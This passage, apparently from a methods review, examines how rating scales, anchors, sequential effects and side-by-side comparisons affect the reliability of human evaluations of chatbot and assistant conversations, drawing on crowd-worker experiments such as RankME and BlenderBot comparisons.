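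Extra scale points may also be useful in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five-point, three-point and binary toxicity ratings as training data. All three reduced toxicity, but the effect was 22% larger with five-point ratings than with binary ones (0.242 against 0.198).

The value of a finer scale depends partly on how the developer combines the answers. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) gives the example of two policies with equal approval on a yes/no question. A finer scale could show that opinion on one is far more polarised, but averaging would discard much of that detail. The advantage of more sophisticated ways of combining ratings grew with the number of points on the scale and could be significant with as few as five.

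### Ratios, rankings and sliders

Some researchers have replaced the short scale with magnitude estimation. The rater sees a reference text with a fixed score, say 100, and scores other texts in proportion, giving 200 to one that seems twice as good and 50 to one that seems half as good. There is no top score, so the rater can always score a better text higher.

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) compared a six-point scale with two forms of magnitude estimation: a plain form, in which raters judged one text at a time, and a rank-based form, in which they judged the outputs of three systems together. Three crowd workers rated each of 100 outputs per system, all short texts that put structured data into words. When the workers judged each quality in a separate task, the intraclass correlation for overall quality was 0.41 on the six-point scale, 0.60 with plain magnitude estimation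 and 0.68 with the rank-based form. For naturalness, it was 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. For informativeness, which raters could check against the data, the three methods gave similar correlations, from 0.78 to 0.82.

The advantage was less clear when workers judged all three qualities in one task. The six-point scale then did best on informativeness, at 0.93 against 0.72 for the rank-based form, and every method did badly on naturalness and overall quality. Judging each quality in a separate task may have helped at least as much as the scale did.

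*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) reports a similar comparison on chat. Three models each wrote a reply to 50 conversations from Reddit, and four groups of 40 crowd workers judged the replies for readability and coherence. One group used a six-point scale. Two used magnitude estimation, scoring each reply relative to a human reply. The human reply's score was fixed at 100 for one of these groups and calculated by a formula for each conversation for the other. The fourth group used best-worst scaling, in which raters normally pick the best and worst items in a set but here ranked the three replies.

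| Method | Readability: consistency | Readability: agreement | Coherence: consistency | Coherence: agreement | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 33.0 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 42.8 |
| Magnitude estimation, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 43.0 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 32.5 |

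The fall from 0.75 to 0.59 on the six-point scale would be expected if raters ordered the replies similarly but set their scores at different levels. Ranking removes that problem because everyone hands out the same ranks. Magnitude estimation did best with the fixed reference, but it took about 30% longer, and its scores for readability and coherence correlated at 0.79, against 0.10 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the reference number pulled both scores towards it. If so, some of the extra agreement comes from that number rather than the quality of the replies.

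These coefficients probably describe the average of all 40 workers' ratings, because they mostly fall when Santhanam and Shaikh split the workers into smaller groups, as the reliability of an average does when fewer ratings go into it. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a consistency of only about 0.07 for a single worker's readability ratings on the six-point scale, and 0.32 with the fixed reference.

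Best-worst scaling is still used despite its mediocre result here. Choosing the best and worst of four items settles five of the six possible comparisons between them. An item's score is the number of times raters chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of sets it appeared in, as *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) explains. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used 718 such choices to measure the intensity of praise in different sentences, on the grounds that the method produces more consistent fine-grained judgements than direct scores. The method works well for outside raters with many transcripts. A user in the middle of a conversation usually has nothing to compare that conversation with, and a ranking cannot show that every item in the set was bad.

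Sliders keep the rating absolute and can fit into a chat window. In Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, crowd workers held conversations of at least ten messages with five chat systems and a sixth that gave deliberately garbled replies. After each conversation they used a 0–100 slider to say how far they agreed with seven statements, such as that the conversation was fun. The researchers discarded workers whose ratings did not clearly separate the garbled system from the others, which removed 31% of workers in one run and 44% in a repeat. They then standardised each remaining worker's scores:

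standardised score = (score − worker's mean) / worker's standard deviation

The scores are corrected for harsh and generous raters and for those who use only part of the slider. The average scores of ten systems had a correlation of 0.969 between the two runs. Pairs of workers who passed the check agreed less closely, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7.

Ji and colleagues did not test a coarse scale under the same conditions, so their result does not show that the slider was responsible. Each system's average came from about a hundred conversations after filtering, and averages over that many ratings might well repeat on a five-point scale too. Standardising is harder with periodic ratings on a three-point scale. A user who answers "good" at all four checkpoints has a standard deviation of zero, so standardising their ratings would mean dividing by zero. Ji's workers also all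 met a similar mix of systems, whereas a user of a released product with a low average may be a harsh rater or may have had bad conversations. Subtracting the average would hide the bad conversations.

### One more point or one more rater

Developers who choose a coarse scale usually want it to be quick, to attract more answers and to avoid a false impression of precision. Preston and Colman's respondents rated short scales as quicker to use, but the three-point scale's speed rating was only 3 out of 100 higher than the seven-point scale's. The 101-point scale was rated much lower. These ratings were impressions, not measured times, but they suggest that cutting a scale from seven points to three saves little time.

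The worry about precision is better supported. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), pilot participants found a 1–5 scale for the style of a reply confusing, so the researchers cut it to three levels. They rated whether a reply was reasonable with a yes/no answer instead of a finer scale or a pairwise comparison. They concluded that if people mainly see reasonableness as a yes/no matter, asking which of two replies is more reasonable adds noise and lowers agreement. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, also favour yes/no labels over 1–5 ratings, but for specific behaviours, such as whether a reply contradicts something the system said earlier. "How is this going?" is a different kind of question, because people can plausibly feel many degrees of satisfaction. A developer can also merge the points of a fine scale later, but can't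 recover finer distinctions from a coarse one.

The threshold model can show whether adding points to the scale helps more than adding raters. The table gives the correlation between the average rating and the quality that raters perceive in common, using a single-rater reliability of 0.30 before rounding, as in the earlier Spearman–Brown example. The calculation assumes that raters share the same thresholds and make independent errors.

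| Answers on the scale | One rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Three, equally common | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Four, equally common | 0.51 | – |
| Unlimited | 0.55 | – |
| Three, split 80/14/6 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| The same, with "good" split evenly in two | 0.49 | – |

When raters use all three answers equally often and single-rater reliability is below about 0.70, adding a second rater reduces error more than adding any number of points to the scale, because most of the error comes from the rater rather than from rounding. Going from three points to four reduces error less than adding a second rater unless single-rater reliability is above 0.9, which few ratings of conversations are likely to reach.

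Adding a fourth answer and adding a second rater are much closer in value when ratings bunch at the top of the scale. A fourth answer above "good" then raises the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49, nearly as much as a second rater does, and requires almost nothing extra. This gain depends on users dividing their answers between "good" and "excellent". If nearly all of them moved up to "excellent", the ratings would bunch at the top again.

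A developer estimating average quality across many conversations can compensate for having one fewer point on the scale by getting more users to answer. If users spread their answers evenly, a three-point scale needs only 8% more answers than a four-point scale to be equally sensitive. If 80% of users answer "good", it needs 59% more answers than a scale that splits "good" in two. None of these experiments measured how many people respond when they are free to ignore the question, so it is unknown whether a shorter scale would get that many extra answers.

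The developer can learn more about how one user feels by adding points to the scale or asking that user more than one question. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, averaging the answers to three questions recovered the true score better than using one answer, particularly when error was large, and did not change the best number of points. But asking three questions at every checkpoint would interrupt the conversation for longer, the burden a coarse scale is meant to avoid.

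## Experiments on scale anchors

A finer scale helps only if raters interpret its points in roughly the same way. Scale anchors, the labels and descriptions attached to those points, are meant to ensure this.

Psychologists also use "anchor" in the term "anchoring bias", which is the pull of a judgement towards a number or example the person has already seen. Scale anchors are hard to separate from this bias in practice, because raters see them before they judge.

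*Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating* (1987) describes an experiment in which 180 people watched videotaped lectures and rated them on scales illustrated with examples of good or bad performance. The examples came from the tapes but weren't typical of the lecturer, and ratings moved towards them. Whether people read the scale before or after watching made no significant difference, which suggests that the examples affected what they remembered more than what they noticed. Periodic ratings also rely on memory when each one covers several exchanges. If the scale in the spreadsheet conversation defined "bad" as "the assistant made a mistake that affected your work", that definition would remind the user of the broken formula and could lower their rating of the whole conversation.

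### From end labels to vignettes

The simplest anchors are labels at the two ends of a scale, such as "Terrible" and "Perfect". In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) consider such labels helpful but often insufficient. They also discuss self-anchoring scales, on which people name the best and worst examples they can think of and then place themselves in between. Self-anchoring often makes ratings less reliable, and the ratings still aren't comparable if people know different examples. For instance, someone who has used only one assistant, a mediocre one, has a different "best" from someone who has used ten.

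Raters have to guess less about what the points on a scale mean when every point is labelled, and less still when each point has a description of behaviour. In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed a method for writing such descriptions, which they called retranslation. People familiar with the work write examples of good and poor performance, each meant to illustrate a particular quality, and a second group sorts the examples by quality. Examples that the second group puts under the wrong quality are left out of the scale. Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, developed scales of this type for rating engineers.

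Behavioral expectation scales may work less well outside the setting they were written for. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales Are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compares a borrowed scale of this kind with a plain numbered one. The borrowed scale was slightly better for inter-rater reliability and raters' confidence, but raters using the numbered scale were less lenient and better at distinguishing between the people they rated. The borrowed scale probably did worse on these two measures because the raters had not helped to write it and some of its examples did not fit the new setting. A developer who uses a scale written for customer-service chatbots to rate a coding assistant could have the same problems.

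Worked examples can also serve as the points on a scale. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a personnel manual, describes a method in which the rater chooses five people they know, from the most to the least able, and assigns them 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5. The rater then judges everyone else against these five. Five reference conversations could serve the same purpose for rating an assistant, provided all raters use the same five. In calibration rounds, raters score the same examples separately, discuss their disagreements and try again.

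King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes, which let researchers measure how each person uses a scale and correct for the differences afterwards, rather than trying to make everyone use it in the same way. People first rate their own situation, then rate several fictional people on the same scale. In a survey about political influence, one vignette described a woman whose neighbours were about to vote out a representative over the lack of clean water. Another described a man who could not vote and suffered in silence.

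The simplest correction replaces a person's answer with its position among their vignette ratings. Suppose a developer writes two vignettes about assistants. In the lower one, the assistant keeps repeating a mistake after the user points it out. In the higher one, it makes a single mistake and fixes it at once. The corrected score runs from 1 to 5:

| User's rating of their own conversation | Corrected score |
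|---|---|
| Below the lower vignette | 1 |
| Equal to the lower vignette | 2 |
| Between the two | 3 |
| Equal to the higher vignette | 4 |
| Above the higher vignette | 5 |

Two users both rate their own conversation "fine" and the lower vignette "bad". The first rates the higher vignette "good" and gets a corrected score of 3. The second, a harsher rater, rates that vignette "fine" and gets a 4. The correction recovers a difference that does not appear in their original ratings.

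King and colleagues tested the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the uncorrected answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of the man in the vignette who suffered in silence.

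The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette the same way, and that people apply the same standard to it as to their own experience. The second assumption is doubtful for conversations with an assistant, since a user may be more annoyed by a broken formula in their own budget than by reading about one in someone else's. A three-point scale also limits the correction. A user who rates the higher vignette "good" cannot get a 5, however well their own conversation went, because the scale has no answer above "good".

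Only some users need to rate vignettes, however. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that estimates thresholds from a sample of people and applies them to others with similar characteristics. In *Comparability of self rated health* (Salomon, Tandon and Murray, 2004), 3,012 people in six countries rated their own health, but only 406 rated vignettes.

### A reference reply valued at 100

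Santhanam and Shaikh's earlier comparison of rating methods did not establish whether a reference reply had made raters more consistent by pulling their scores towards its value. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested this with 77 crowd workers in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. Each worker rated the readability and coherence of 50 sets of replies. Each set contained three models' replies to the same Reddit conversation, and workers could give any number as a score.

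The experiment had a two-by-two design. Some workers saw a reference reply, taken from the original conversation, with its readability and coherence both set at 100, while others saw no reference. Within each group, some workers answered both questions on one screen and others answered them on separate screens.

| Questions on a screen | Reference reply | Workers | Mean rating | Intraclass correlation, readability | Intraclass correlation, coherence |
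|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both | Yes | 22 | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One | No | 18 | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One | Yes | 19 | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

With both questions on one screen, the reference raised the mean rating by 14 points and made ratings more consistent on both qualities. The correlations used to measure consistency probably describe ratings averaged over all workers in a group, as in the earlier study. If so, the reliability of a single worker's readability ratings is about 0.14 without the reference and 0.35 with it, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The group with the reference had four more workers, but that alone would have raised the readability correlation only from 0.74 to about 0.78.

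With one question per screen, the mean rose by 8 points and consistency on coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, but consistency on readability fell slightly. Santhanam and colleagues attributed the 0.15 to coherence being more subjective. This can't be the whole explanation, because workers without a reference reached 0.76 on coherence when they also rated readability on the same screen. With 18 workers, a few careless or confused ones may have been enough to produce the 0.15.

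The rise in the means also depends on few people. Santhanam and colleagues split the workers by whether they took more or less than the average time of 57 minutes. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, and only one reproduces the overall means. By that set, 50 of the 77 workers were faster than average, and among them the reference raised the mean by only about 2 points, whether a screen showed one question or both. Among the slower workers, it raised the mean by 33 points with both questions on a screen and by 24 with one. The 33-point gap depends heavily on seven slow workers without a reference, whose ratings averaged 39.65.

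Santhanam and colleagues conclude that people who spend longer on the task become anchored. Another possibility is that a few workers, who had no reference value or upper limit, simply chose small numbers. A reference value of 100 gives everyone the same unit, which is what a scale anchor is supposed to do. The experiment can't separate this effect from anchoring bias. It also can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text, as Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge, because workers saw both or neither.

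### Agreement without accuracy

None of the replies had a known true readability, so the experiment cannot show whether 73 was closer to the truth than 59. Higher agreement between raters doesn't show this either. A uniform pull towards 100 would shrink real differences and errors alike, leaving the intraclass correlation roughly unchanged, but a pull towards a point that varies between items can raise it. For example, if an unusually witty reference makes the three replies beside it look dull to everyone, raters will agree on low scores that have little to do with the replies.

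This can be put in numbers. Suppose each rating is a weighted average of the rater's own impression and an anchor that differs between items, is the same for all raters and has nothing to do with quality:

rating = (1 − w) · (quality + error) + w · anchor

This example keeps the earlier single-rater reliability of 0.30 and assumes an anchor that varies as much as the raters' own impressions, with a weight w of 0.4. The anchor raises the calculated reliability from 0.30 to 0.52, because the formula counts the anchor's shared pull on raters as a real difference between items. But it lowers the correlation between one rating and true quality from 0.55 to 0.46. For the average of ten raters, the drop is larger, from 0.90 to 0.61.

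*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports such a loss of accuracy in a task with clearer right answers. Five trained students marked the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student worked from scratch and a second corrected the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser (a program that analyses grammar) without being told the output's source.

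In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, both parsers scored about 82% against the version made from scratch. Each scored 88% or 89% against the version made by correcting its own output, so the students had accepted many of the parser's choices. The fifth student compared the versions without knowing their sources and preferred the one made from scratch in 57% to 64% of disagreements. A developer who asks outside raters to correct a model's suggested score should expect their scores to be drawn toward it in a similar way.

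Written guidelines can also raise agreement without making ratings more accurate. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, six pairs of researchers acted as separate research groups. They all rated chat replies for appropriateness, information content and human-likeness, starting from one-sentence definitions and using a five-point scale for each. The members of each pair rated 50 replies separately, then had 30 minutes to discuss their disagreements. Groups 1 and 2 rated the same 50 again, in a new order, until their average kappa reached 0.7, before moving on to new replies. Groups 3 to 6 rated new replies in every round. After two to five rounds, all the pairs rated 400 more replies and wrote guidelines for crowd workers.

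Groups 1 and 2 reached the 0.7 threshold, but agreement was lower between the two groups than within each pair because they had settled on different meanings. For information content, Group 1 looked at how specific a reply was, while Group 2 counted its sentences and checked whether its information was valid. Groups 3 to 6 never reached the threshold, and they also interpreted the scales differently. Groups 3 and 6 judged human-likeness from the reply alone, so they could give a high score to a reply that copied the user's message word for word, but Groups 4 and 5 would have scored it lower.

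These choices could substantially change a model's ranking. OpenAI's GPT-3 had the highest average rating for information content among ten sources of replies in Group 4's ratings, at 4.31, but ranked ninth in Group 6's, at 2.56.

Crowd workers then rated the same 400 replies using the guidelines. Lee and colleagues report these kappas:

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Human-likeness |
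|---|---|---|---|
| Both using Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using Group 1's, one using Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers mostly agreed more when they used the same guidelines, though the difference was small for appropriateness, which all the groups had understood similarly. Agreement was far below the researchers' 0.7, even though the workers had qualified by agreeing closely with the researchers in a pilot. Group 1's guidelines described every point of every scale, with examples, yet workers using them reached a kappa of only 0.09 for information content. Part of the gap is probably due to the researchers having reached 0.7 on replies they had already rated and discussed.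 The rest suggests that the pairs left much of what they had agreed on out of the written guidelines.

Group 4's guidelines produced the highest agreement on information content (0.54) and human-likeness (0.56). They also linked the qualities to one another. For example, a reply that made sense but did not relate to the conversation got the lowest score for human-likeness. As a result, Group 4's average scores for the three qualities were within about half a point of one another for every source of replies, while Group 6's were up to 2.4 points apart. Group 4's high agreement may have arisen because its workers were rating something close to a single quality three times.

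All the researchers co-wrote the paper, and each group was a single pair. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a high kappa reported without an explanation of how the raters reached it.

### The last answer as a reference point

Even good anchors may influence ratings less as a conversation goes on. A user who read the definition of "fine" before exchange 3 may not reread it at exchange 9, and may instead rate against their own previous answer, which is more recent and easier to compare with how things feel now.

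Laboratory research on absolute judgement suggests that people do rely on recent items in this way. In an absolute identification task, participants might hear tones of different loudness and identify each by its number in the set. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) review decades of such experiments in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*. People can easily distinguish neighbouring tones heard in pairs, but when they identify tones one at a time, their answers convey only about 2.2 bits of information, equivalent to identifying four or five levels perfectly. Their answers are also biased towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones.

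Stewart and colleagues explain this with a model that needs no lasting memory of absolute levels. A person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, then adds it to the correct answer they were given for the previous one. Brown, Marley and Lacouture dispute this explanation. They found that people are more accurate after large jumps between items, and argued that the model could not predict this without failing elsewhere. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict it, though it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two further experiments as evidence against the model. The sequential effects are well established, but their cause is disputed.

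Users who rate an assistant never learn the correct rating, which makes experiments without feedback more relevant. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, had 25 people guess the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs, in a different random order for each person. They fitted this equation to the logarithms of the prices:

guess = constant + 0.51 · true price + 0.16 · previous guess − 0.03 · previous true price

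The numbers are averages across participants. For 23 of the 25, guesses were biased towards the previous guess, although the effect was statistically significant for only nine. Doubling the previous guess raised the next one by about 12%. The previous chair accounted for about 4% of the variance in guesses, compared with 49% for the true price of the current chair. In a later pair of experiments, telling people the true prices reduced the influence of their last guess.

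A pull of this size could still matter at checkpoints that follow a failure. Suppose it acts on how good a conversation feels, and a user normally answers "good" 80% of the time, "fine" 14% and "bad" 6%. Right after a "bad" answer, the share of "good" answers would fall to about 70%, even if quality had returned to its usual level. The "fine" at exchange 9 of the spreadsheet conversation might then come from the user's previous answer, even if the question was only about the latest reply.

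Raters see the chairs seconds apart, though, while checkpoints may be several minutes apart, and nobody seems to have measured the effect over that interval. Measuring it would be difficult because a bad stretch of conversation often continues. Two "bad" ratings in a row are evidence of a sequential effect only if a separate measure shows how good the conversation was at each point.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) predicted each rating from the rater's previous one while controlling for a separate estimate of the right answer. When reliable workers rated translations on a 100-point slider, their scores were slightly closer to their previous score than expected, with a coefficient of 0.03. The coefficient was 0.19 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers were instead less likely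 to repeat the answer they had just given. They may have expected the answers to alternate, or each item may have looked different in contrast to the previous one.

The pull also weakened with practice. Among reliable workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think this may be because workers were settling into the scale. A user who gives four ratings in a conversation gets much less practice. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* also reports that annotators' judgements depend on the order in which they see the items. Crowd workers' scores can also shift from one day to the next. Interaction Quality ratings of telephone calls limit one source of variation by starting every call at 5.

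### What recalibration can repair

Sequential effects do not average out if everyone sees the items in the same order. In Mathur and colleagues' translation data, a single worker's score was 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. When the scores of 15 workers were averaged, the gap was still 0.12 because they had all seen the same sequence. If each worker saw the items in a separate random order, these errors would be independent, and averaging would reduce them.

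Developers can vary the order in which outside raters judge separate excerpts, but users always reach exchange 6 after exchange 3. If users tend to become stricter as a conversation goes on, collecting more conversations will make the estimated trend in quality more precise without removing the error this causes.

Correcting for each rater's average doesn't remove changes in harshness during a session, because a rater who becomes half a point harsher still makes the later material look worse. Detecting the change requires material whose quality stays the same. One option is hidden repeats, in which raters score the same item early and late without being told. The translation batches included ten repeats, along with ten deliberately degraded translations and ten by a human expert. Workers counted as reliable if their scores differed less between repeats than between a translation and its degraded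 version.

Ten repeats can reveal only a large drift in one rater. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average change across ten repeats has a standard error of about 0.22. A drift of half a point would usually be detectable, but a drift of 0.2 would not. Raters who remember their first answer may also repeat it, which can hide the drift. Pooling repeats from many raters gives a better estimate of the group's average drift, but not of any one rater's.

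Recalibration is meant to undo the drift by bringing raters back to the anchors partway through. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that it needs repeating. Agreement in Groups 1 and 2 dropped when they moved to new replies, then rose again after more discussion, faster than it had the first time. Outside raters can recalibrate every few dozen transcripts. For users, the nearest equivalent is to show the definitions beside the answer buttons at every checkpoint, though the definitions may bias the answers, as the lecture examples did.

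A developer who monitors a product can also have a panel of outside raters score the same set of old transcripts every month, mixed in with new ones. If the share of "good" ratings falls from 80% to 74% on the old transcripts and from 80% to 70% on the new ones, then about six points of the ten-point fall probably come from stricter raters and four from the assistant. This corrects only the panel's ratings. Users' standards may be changing at a different rate, for instance because they have tried a better assistant elsewhere. Asking a sample of users to rate the same few vignettes each month would help measure that change.

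## Experiments comparing ratings after each turn, ratings at the end and side-by-side choices

Shifting standards matter less when a rater judges two assistants together, because a rater who has become harsher is harsher on both. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for pairwise comparison on this basis, since choosing the better of two conversations doesn't require a rater to hold the same standard from one conversation to the next, as scoring does. Two experiments on older chatbots tested how much this helps in practice, and their results appear to disagree.

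### Five methods, four chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three similar models. The first was the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (word fragments). The second had only 90 million parameters. The third also had 2.7 billion parameters but was trained only on Reddit, without the later fine-tuning on purpose-built dialogues.

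Crowd workers exchanged six messages a side with the chatbots while playing a character described in a few sentences. The five methods were:

- **Choice after each reply.** Two chatbots answered every message, and the worker picked the better answer. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer.
- **Choice between conversations with people.** A worker read two finished conversations, one from each chatbot, and picked the better chatbot.
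- **Choice between self-chats.** This worked the same way, except that each chatbot had been talking to itself.
- **Ratings after each reply.** A worker talked to one chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting.
- **Rating at the end.** The same worker then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

Smith and colleagues put all five on one scale by drawing pairs of single-chatbot ratings at random and counting how often BlenderBot 3B's was higher. The table shows its win rates.

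| Comparison | Question | Choice after each reply | Choice between conversations with people | Choice between self-chats | Ratings after each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Preferred | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length | More human | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Length | More interesting | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Size | Preferred | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
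| Size | More human | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Size | More interesting | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preferred | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Fine-tuning | More human | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | More interesting | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

The 93% for preference in the fine-tuning comparison is the share of conversations that BlenderBot 3B won. It won 80% of the individual choices, and leaving out the first reply, which was usually a greeting, raised this to 82%. Counting each conversation as a win for the chatbot that had won more of the remaining choices raised it to 93%. Smith and colleagues picked these rules because the rules separated the chatbots most clearly, and applied similar ones to the ratings after each reply.

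Majority voting improved those ratings much less. Across the last four replies of each conversation, workers marked 71% of BlenderBot 3B's replies as engaging, and in 73% of conversations they marked at least two of the four. If they had judged each reply independently, the second figure would have been about 92%. Many workers must have marked nearly every reply or hardly any, so four marks from one person gave little more information than one. Choosing between two replies cancels out the worker's general leniency, so repeated choices add more information.

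This helps explain why the final ratings beat the ratings after each reply in all nine rows of the table, even though both came from the same conversations. For each chatbot and question, there were on average 411 ratings of replies and 68 final ratings. When Smith and colleagues averaged the two kinds, the combination that detected differences fastest gave the final rating five or ten times the weight. The final ratings probably also benefited from their five-point scale, since each reply was rated only yes or no.

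### Hours of work and days of collection

Choices after each reply took an average of 5.73 hours of work per pair of chatbots per question, and choices between conversations took 6.03. Collecting both kinds of single-chatbot rating took 4.39 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions at once. Three comparisons on three questions therefore took about 52 hours for choices after each reply, 54 for choices between conversations and 18 for single-chatbot ratings. Single-chatbot ratings save more time as the number of assistants grows, because each new assistant needs only its own ratings, whereas comparing every pair of ten assistants would take 45 comparisons.

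The cheaper ratings, however, depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowd workers were available on different days. So Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings for all four chatbots at the same time to keep the comparison fair.

They also split each method's results into 45-minute blocks of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. Its standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for choices between self-chats, 8 to 11 for choices after each reply, 12 to 14 for ratings after each reply and 14 to 16 for ratings at the end. Much of the difference is because workers can make more quick choices than full conversations in 45 minutes. Majority voting made the choices after each reply less stable, with standard deviations of 13 to 24 points, because it reduces each conversation to a single result.

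A developer monitoring a product could guard against such day effects by keeping a small share of users on the old version of the assistant, so that both versions get ratings from the same mix of people on the same days.

### Why no method won everywhere

A different method did best in each of the three comparisons. In the length comparison, workers choosing between two chatbots could easily see which one wrote more, and they tended to prefer it. Workers rating a single chatbot had no other replies to compare with.

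In the fine-tuning comparison, the Reddit chatbot often gave replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that this was more obvious to someone waiting for an answer to their own message than to someone reading a finished conversation. Readers found BlenderBot 3B more human in only 54% of comparisons, compared with 93% of conversations when workers chose between replies as they chatted.

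The size comparison produced small differences, and methods that covered the whole conversation did slightly better. The large and small chatbots may have been similar in quality, and an earlier study had found no significant difference between them in self-chats. The chatbots' average final scores for preference were 4.19 and 3.97. With a standard deviation of about 1 point, reliably detecting that gap would take over 300 conversations per chatbot. Smith and colleagues had about 68, so the ranking of methods in these three rows could easily be chance.

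When raters chose between first replies by preference, the larger chatbot won only 26% of the time, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often than the smaller one. By the sixth reply, it was winning 62% of the time.

Treating a higher win rate as a sign of better measurement assumes that BlenderBot 3B was the better chatbot. That assumption is safest for the fine-tuning comparison. In the length comparison, seeing two replies side by side may reveal a preference that users would hardly notice in ordinary use, when they see one assistant at a time. A developer who relied on these choices could make an assistant wordier for users who would have been just as satisfied with shorter replies.

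### Longer conversations rated by readers

Finch and colleagues used longer conversations, averaging 30 messages each, and had outside raters judge all of them. Forty-six students held 400 conversations with four chatbots chosen in late 2021. Experienced annotators from a commercial platform then judged the conversations using four methods. They scored each reply from 1 to 5, scored each whole conversation on the same scale, chose between pairs of conversations, and gave yes/no labels for specific behaviours in each reply, such as the chatbot contradicting itself or ignoring the user. The first three methods used the same eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality.

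The four chatbots form six pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly at the 5% level under each method, with 32 conversations per chatbot for the ratings and 32 pairs of conversations for the side-by-side choices.

| Method | Median time per conversation | Estimated cost for 400 conversations | Pairs told apart on overall quality | Pairs told apart, average over all labels |
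|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each reply | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 | 4 of 6 | 3.3 |
| Score for the conversation | 2.8 minutes | $374 | 1 of 6 | 2.3 |
| Choice between conversations | 4.4 minutes | $290 | 1 of 6 | 0.8 |
| Yes/no behaviour labels | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 | – | 3.3 |

The paper gives 4.4 minutes per conversation for choices, but its cost estimate is consistent only if that is the time for a pair of conversations, so choices took about 2.2 minutes per conversation. The 15.2 minutes for behaviour labels covers only the final selection of labels, while the 3.3 pairs is an average over all 16 candidate labels, which together took 25.6 minutes.

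The 19.9 minutes for scoring every reply covers eight passes through the conversation, one for each quality. A developer interested in only one quality would need a single pass of about 2.5 minutes. Annotators received $0.70 for scoring every reply on one quality and $0.60 for scoring the whole conversation on all eight. Rating every reply is therefore expensive mainly when there are many qualities to rate.

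Annotators agreed little with one another, whether they gave scores or made choices. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on conversations that two annotators had judged. For overall quality, alpha was 0.29 with scores and 0.47 with choices. Averaged across all eight qualities, it was 0.28 with scores and 0.30 with choices. All four values are well below 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff required for even tentative conclusions.

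Annotators agreed more on most of the behaviour labels, which concerned something definite. They had also practised each labelling task on three example conversations, with corrections, and only those who made few mistakes could continue. The paper describes no such training for the other methods, so the training may explain part of the higher agreement. Smaller tasks also seem to have helped. In pilot tests, agreement among graduate-level annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after the researchers split three large labelling tasks into smaller ones.

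### Whether the replies were counted as independent

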